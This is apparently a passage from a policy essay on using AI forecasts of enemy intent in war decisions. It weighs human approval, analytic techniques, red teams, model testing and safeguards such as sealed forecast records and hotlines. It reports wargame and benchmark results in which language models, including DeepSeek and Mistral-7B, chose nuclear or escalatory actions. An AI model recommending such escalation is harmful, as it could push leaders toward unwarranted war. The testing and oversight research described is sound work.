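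Bessent's pledge did not appear in the written statements that followed the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Even a detailed version of the pledge would do little about forecasts, because a president who orders a strike after reading a program's output would satisfy the requirement that a human be involved.

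Xi's visit to Washington two months earlier produced the written results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum does not appear to concern AI, but it could be the most useful item for a government with an alarming forecast, because it might give officers a way to ask about an exercise before reacting to it.

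### The argument over speed

Advocates of AI warning systems argue that they give leaders more time. If software can sort satellite images and intercepts in minutes instead of a day, a cabinet has the rest of the day to call allies, question the opponent or move troops quietly. A program that pieced together the signs of the 2023 Hamas attack sooner might have given Israeli commanders time to take a modest precaution.

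They also argue that opponents will not slow down. Deeks and colleagues quote a senior Obama-era Pentagon official who said that robots waiting for human permission would lose to enemy AI that did not need it. The official's argument is strongest in cyberspace, where an attack can finish before anyone reads the alert. Even there, Deeks and colleagues would limit the automatic response to the minimum needed to stop the attack until a person can assess it.

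The first argument against using force on the basis of a forecast is that the information behind it may be unreliable. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* warns that users of generative AI often can't check where its information came from, which is dangerous when they are deciding what counts as an imminent threat. It cites an investigation by The Markup in which fewer than 1% of a predictive policing program's predictions matched reported crimes. The comparison with policing is loose, but the concern about sources fits the false report of 2026 that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship. The military's quick reaction made that error more dangerous.

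Before the attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023, analysts had evidence of the plans in time but discounted it, so slow analysis was not the main problem there either. A faster program would have given them the same evidence sooner, but they would still have doubted it unless the program also changed their minds about the opponent.

The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence* accepts that AI may improve awareness and speed up decisions, but argues that it can't end the security dilemma because states will remain uncertain about one another. If both sides use the time they gain from faster warning to shorten their preparations for a strike, each may end up with less warning than before.

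The effect of faster warning therefore depends largely on whether a government uses it to think for longer or to strike sooner. In the earlier example with a 15% forecast, waiting for evidence has a lower expected loss than striking at once unless a planned attack has more than a 63% chance of coming before the evidence does. At a forecast of 50%, that threshold falls to 11%. Earlier warning favours patience because the evidence is more likely to arrive in time. Automatic retaliation discourages patience in an opponent who expects it, because that opponent has less time to wait for evidence.

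## Checks suited to forecasts of hostile intent

Most rules on military AI rely on a person to approve what a machine proposes. Approval works best when the person can check the output against other evidence, such as a recent photograph of each building on a target list. An officer who receives a forecast of a 15% chance of attack has nothing similar to check it against, because the opponent hides its intention from her as well as from the model. She has usually read the same reports as the model, and she may share the assumptions it picked up from human writing.

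A reviewer's approval may be weak evidence that a forecast of intent is right, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a reviewer who can check outputs against a good photograph approves 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If an output starts with a 15% chance of being right, her approval raises that to 77%. Suppose instead that she reviews warnings of attack, and approves 90% of those that are right and 80% of those that are wrong. Her approval then raises the chance of attack from 15% to only 17%. Automation bias would bring the two approval rates even closer together, making her approval weaker evidence still.

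A person still has to decide whether a risk justifies a war, and take responsibility for that decision. Leaving judgements about intent to people, as CSET advises, and limiting AI to narrow questions would keep a president from giving a bad forecast extra weight because it came from a machine. However, the analysts who misread Egypt's intentions in 1973 did so without AI. A useful check has to add something the forecast did not contain, or limit the damage if the forecast is wrong.

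### Weighing explanations by the harm of rejecting them

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a check of this kind after reviewing the American estimates of 1984. Its method, comparative risk assessment, is meant to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and explaining away whatever doesn't fit. Analysts first write out each major explanation in full. For the Soviet war scare, the board gave three examples:

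1. Soviet leaders had not changed their thinking, and were using propaganda and deception to slow the American build-up and divide the United States from its allies.
2. Kremlin factions were exaggerating the American threat because of a power struggle and to deflect blame for the poor economy.
3. Soviet leaders really believed that the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

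Analysts then give each explanation two weights. One is a rough probability, which can be as loose as "slightly better than even". The other is the harm their country would suffer if it rejected that explanation and the explanation was true. The board did not say how to combine the weights. The simplest way is to multiply them, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Explanation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Product |
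|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Power struggle | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Real fear | 20% | 20 | 4.0 |

Real fear is the least likely explanation in the table, but it should have the most influence on what the government does next. It would still have the most influence at any probability above about 4%, so analysts who put it at 10% and analysts who put it at 30% could give the same advice.

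The two mistakes cause different harms because they lead to different actions. If Washington had wrongly believed that Moscow was afraid, it would probably not have done anything that made war more likely. Wrongly dismissing a real fear might have led it to hold a provocative exercise or move forces in a way that set off Soviet warning systems.

The result depends on which explanations analysts include. The board's examples left out the possibility that the Soviet government planned to attack regardless of what Washington did. Suppose analysts gave this explanation a 5% probability, taken from the probability they had given to propaganda, and a harm of 100. Multiplying the two gives 5.0, which is higher than the product for real fear. The two explanations call for opposite responses, as in the deterrence and spiral models. Multiplying probability by harm shows which explanations a plan has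 to allow for, but not which plan to choose. Officials would still have to look for steps that make sense under both explanations, such as protecting command posts while postponing an exercise.

An official who wants a strike could also inflate the weight given to a missed attack until almost any probability of attack would justify striking, as with the threshold formula. An agency could make this harder by having different people set the two weights.

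The evidence for the method is a single case that the board examined with hindsight. Outside readers reportedly reviewed both 1984 estimates, and both contained alternative scenarios, but the analysts still defended one conclusion. Listing alternatives was therefore not enough. The intelligence officer responsible for warning objected that the August draft was too categorical. Procedure did not allow him to comment in the estimate itself, so he sent its drafter a memo.

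The board also wanted estimates to list future developments that would change their conclusions, so that readers would know when to doubt them. The board expected better estimates only if policymakers insisted on them.

### Competing hypotheses and red teams

Many agencies already train analysts to challenge their own conclusions. One of the best-known methods is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. She marks how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, then adds up only the inconsistencies. She judges the hypothesis with the fewest to be the most likely.

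This rule can discard a lot of information. Suppose four reports strongly suggest an attack and are only barely consistent with a bluff, while one announcement of a routine exercise counts against an attack. The rule favors the bluff because nothing contradicts it. An opponent who knew the rule could exploit it by planting one reassuring sign.

Experiments have mostly found little benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial in which half of 50 intelligence analysts learned ACH and used it on a test problem. The analysts trained in ACH were no more accurate than the others, and their reasoning was less consistent. One possible reason is that 80% of the analysts without the training drew up a table similar to the one used in ACH anyway.

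Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried a more realistic task, with vague words such as "likely" and sources of varying reliability. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge six cases, either with ACH software or however they liked. The ACH group did no better on tests of consistency, such as whether the probabilities of a hypothesis and its opposite added up to 100%. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy.

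In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. This flaw matters more for intelligence work. If three models had analyzed the same satellite picture, such a user would probably count it as three pieces of evidence.

The layout of the table may be part of the problem. In an experiment by Dhami and colleagues with 161 students and staff at a British university, participants showed less confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns. The standard ACH layout, which reverses this, did not reduce the bias. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias. Both studies used short written problems, however, and no participant had spent years defending one of the hypotheses.

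Teaching analysts to work with base rates looks more promising. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study in which intelligence analysts worked through eight problems, each time rating how likely two hypotheses were and then choosing between them. Only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had rated more likely. After brief training in expressing probabilities as counts, 83% did.

In the border example, an analyst using counts would imagine 100 crises. Troops mass in nine of the ten that lead to an attack and in 27 of the 90 that are bluffs. So nine of the 36 crises with massed troops, or 25%, end in an attack.

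*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American agencies increasingly used techniques like analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) but did not systematically evaluate them. It suggested interviewing analysts, managers and readers to learn how well agencies use these techniques. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that aligning the techniques better with forecasting methods would improve analysts' judgements. Agencies could test that claim by scoring analysts' forecasts.

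A red team is a group that challenges a plan or assessment written by another team. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army founded a school in 2004 to teach the practice, after planning failures in Iraq. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes US military guidance that red teams should be separate from the intelligence staff and send their work through a different chain of approval. Otherwise, the same institutional pressures could shape the work of both groups.

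Israel had a unit of this kind in 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* says that in the three weeks before the attack, the unit's head four times challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. He wrote to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September and made the same case in two meetings. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

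The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff and that senior officials ignored its written warnings. The article recommends training all analysts in structured analysis instead of relying on a few official contrarians. The experiments on ACH give little reason to think such training would have been enough.

If a unit whose job is to disagree argues for war whenever the main assessment predicts peace, it will warn about as often in quiet years as before an attack, and officials will have little reason to change their minds. The unit would be more persuasive if it could also agree with the main assessment, and if it gave probabilities that someone later scored for accuracy.

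### Tests before use

An agency can find some of a model's faults before anyone relies on the model in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues recommend several tests that take little effort and work for questions with no known right answer. One is to repeat a question, because a single run may not be typical. In their nuclear benchmark, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear choices came on prompts where it gave a non-nuclear answer in other runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model will make a given choice. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs.

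Shuffling the answer options can show whether a model favours a particular position in the list. Position made little difference in the benchmark's escalation questions, where models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time. But in the two-option questions about arms control, Llama picked the second option 65% of the time. If "attack likely" were always listed second, a model like this might produce extra warnings just because of the order.

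Swapping country names tests how far a forecast depends on a country's reputation. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of attack when a dossier names North Korea and 10% when the same dossier names France. Analysts now have to justify the gap, though it doesn't prove bias. Changing the language is a similar test. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, a difference that is hard to justify on strategic grounds.

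These tests measure consistency. To measure accuracy, an agency needs cases dated after the model's training ended, which are scarce. If 20 relevant crises happen each year, an agency that adopts a model six months after its training ended will have about ten to test it on, perhaps none of which led to an attack. The agency could also keep its previous model running and investigate whenever the two models' forecasts differ widely, though this would miss any mistakes the two share.

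A model can pass all these tests and still forecast badly. Jensen and colleagues point out that it may also behave differently once an agency adds its own instructions, documents and tools, so the agency has to test the finished system. CSET wants senior decision-makers to take part in the testing so that they can recognise failures.

### Is a calmer model more accurate?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried two remedies for models that tests show to be too aggressive. People without technical training can use both. The study reused the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model plays all eight countries. The model was Mistral-7B, which is small and free for anyone to download, and every game began without a conflict. Elbaum and Panter scored each action on a scale from −2 (steps such as opening peace talks) to 60 (nuclear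 escalation) and ran each version of the game ten times.

One remedy was to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The other was to add up to about 50 words to the prompt, either summarising research on escalation or telling the model to write down private thoughts before acting.

| Version of the game | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
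| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation prompt also cut nuclear actions to zero, from an average of 0.08 per country per game. That average comes to about six nuclear actions across the ten original games, and one or two games may have produced most of them. Countries given the prompt still escalated over time, and their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the original version.

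Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that users can easily change how aggressively this model plays. They tested only one model, though they chose it because they expected it to escalate more readily than larger ones. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, as they acknowledge, so a country that gave up everything it wanted could have received an excellent score.

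The study also can't show whether the calmer model would predict a real opponent better. Suppose a model playing a certain government escalates in 60% of crises, and a new prompt lowers that to 30%. If the real government would escalate in 40% of them, the prompt reduces the error from 20 percentage points to 10, but if the real figure is 55%, the prompt increases the error from 5 points to 25. In 1973, a calmer model of Egypt would probably have produced the same wrong forecast as the analysts who thought Sadat would not attack.

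A prompt that tells a model to be calm may be useful when the model advises one's own government, but when the model plays the opponent, the same prompt builds in the assumption that the opponent is looking for ways to de-escalate. An agency that uses one model for both jobs therefore needs separate prompts, and should judge the forecasting prompt by comparing the model's forecasts with what opponents later do.

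A low temperature can also hide uncertainty. At temperatures near 0, a model almost always gives its most likely answer. A model that threatens force in 30% of runs at a temperature of 1 might never do so at 0.01. An analyst who ran it 100 times at 0.01 would then see no sign of that possibility.

### Sealed records and separate units

An agency can't learn how good its forecasts are if people can quietly revise or forget them. A sealed record stores each forecast with its date, exact wording, deadline and probability, where neither the forecasters nor their managers can change it. Someone else scores the forecast later. A record like this would have settled what Rhombus Power predicted about Ukraine in 2021.

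According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), most national security bureaucracies do not systematically gather data to find and correct errors of judgement. In an experiment it reports, two minutes of training significantly reduced national security officials' overconfidence. Regular feedback from a scored record might help too, but the experiment tested only training.

If a government acts on a warning and no attack comes, the record can't show whether the warning was right. A forecasting system can partly get around this by also recording what it expects to see in the next few days, such as field hospitals opening near the border by Thursday. Reviewers can score those smaller predictions even if the attack never happens. A system that keeps getting them wrong probably misunderstands what the opponent is doing, but good scores don't prove that it understands the opponent's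 aims.

Another safeguard is to separate the unit that forecasts from the one that proposes strikes, because people who want an operation may skew the estimate used to justify it. Israel's experience shows how hard such reforms are. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) explains that Israel's military intelligence branch, Aman, also leads the national assessment of whether war is coming. In 1963 a commission recommended strengthening the foreign ministry's research unit as a counterweight. The Agranat Commission made a similar recommendation after the 1973 war, and three more reviews of the system followed by 2007. Roll attributes the lack of full reform mainly to inertia, Aman's opposition and politicians' lack of interest.

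The evidence on whether separation would have helped is mixed. In 1973 the head of Mossad, the civilian foreign intelligence agency, gave the government a correct warning that it did not heed. By 2023 Aman shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with Shin Bet, but both agencies made the same mistake. Roll traces much of that mistake to Israel's political leaders, who also believed that Hamas wanted quiet. Both wars began with attacks that Israel failed to foresee, so they are only indirect evidence about how to restrain a government that is eager to strike. Separating two forecasting units would also achieve little if both used the same model.

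### Independent evidence and outside review

Before taking an irreversible step, a government can require evidence that doesn't depend on the model. This protects against circular reporting and errors that several systems share. Suppose a model puts the chance of attack at 15%, and a human source then reports an order to attack. If such a report is 20 times more likely when an attack is coming than when one isn't, the chance rises to 78%. But if the source was repeating a rumour already reflected in the model's estimate, the chance should stay at 15%. The government therefore has to trace where each report came from.

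Independent evidence can still be false. Karvetski and Mandel recall that part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on claims fabricated by an informant code-named Curveball. A well-hidden attack may also leave no second source, so a government that followed this rule strictly would sometimes suffer an attack it could have pre-empted. That risk is easier to accept if the government's forces would survive the attack.

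Outside reviewers with access to secret material can find problems that no single agency is looking for. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that American officials struggled to match secret US military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. It also learned that American agencies had used double agents to pass Moscow material that could have suggested plans for a first strike. A forecasting program given data only on the opponent would have the same difficulty, because it could not distinguish a reaction from unprovoked preparation.

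The board's report is dated February 1990, more than five years after the estimates it criticised. Such a late review can improve future forecasts but can't prevent a mistaken strike. Preventing one would take reviewers who already have security clearances, know the system and are available at any hour.

### Asking the other side

A government can also ask its opponent what is going on, preferably over a hotline that both sides have already tested. The call may also calm a frightened opponent. A denial is weak evidence, so the caller learns more by asking for something that an attacker would find hard to give.

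Suppose the forecast chance of attack is 25%, and the government asks its opponent to send some of the troops at the border home by Friday. The government estimates a 60% chance that a harmless opponent would do this and a 10% chance that an attacker would. The chance of attack then falls to about 5% if satellites show the troops leaving, and rises to 43% if they stay.

Hotlines fail when one side won't talk. In 1984 the Kremlin rebuffed a personal emissary carrying a message from Reagan to the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko. McFarlane doubted the war scare partly because the Soviets had not raised it through diplomatic channels. But a frightened government may keep quiet, for example to avoid looking weak. Asking a question can also reveal what a country's satellites have detected, as American protests to India probably did in 1995.

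### Objections about secrecy, delay and cost

Outside reviewers and stored forecasts create more opportunities for leaks, which would show opponents what signs to hide. But a sealed record can stay classified, and a few reviewers with clearances add little to the number of people who already know. Too much secrecy also does harm. By 1988 American intelligence had accepted that reports of the Soviet fear were reliable, but it put this judgement in a tightly restricted annex not meant for policymakers. A more widely read estimate that December repeated the old doubts.

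Delay is a stronger objection, because an attack might come while people are still checking. Governments can reduce the delay by testing the model, appointing reviewers and agreeing what would count as independent evidence before any crisis begins. They can also skip most checks for steps that are easy to reverse, such as moving aircraft to other bases, and use the time gained to check the rest. None of this helps much against missiles that arrive in minutes, and forces that can survive a first strike are better protection against those.

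Some checks cost very little, such as running a model 100 times or giving officials two minutes of training. Moving Israel's national assessments to a civilian body would cost a great deal, according to two former Aman officers whom Roll cites. Agencies already spend money on analytic techniques whose value they have not established, and could use some of it to test them. Checks can also falsely reassure officials who treat a completed checklist as evidence that the forecast is right.

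### Matching checks to stakes

The table below is an original synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Each row adds to the checks in the rows above it.

| Decision | What a wrong forecast could do | Checks to add | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine analysis, such as a monthly report | Mislead later work | Tests before use, repeated runs, sealed record | Issue the forecast and state which checks are missing |
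| Quiet precautions, such as extra satellite passes | Waste money and leave other places unwatched | Several explanations, each with a probability and a harm | Go ahead and review the decision within days |
| Visible alert or mobilisation | Frighten the opponent into attacking | Forecasts with and without the alert, a separate red team, a call to the other side | Start with steps that are clearly defensive |
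| Conventional strike | Start a war with a country that had no plans to attack | Evidence independent of the model, a forecasting unit separate from the strike planners, outside reviewers with clearances | Do not strike on the forecast; protect forces and keep collecting evidence |
| Nuclear alert | Provoke a nuclear attack | Independent evidence of more than one kind, direct contact between leaders, no automatic link between a score and the alert level | Do not raise the alert on the forecast alone; rely on forces that can survive an attack |
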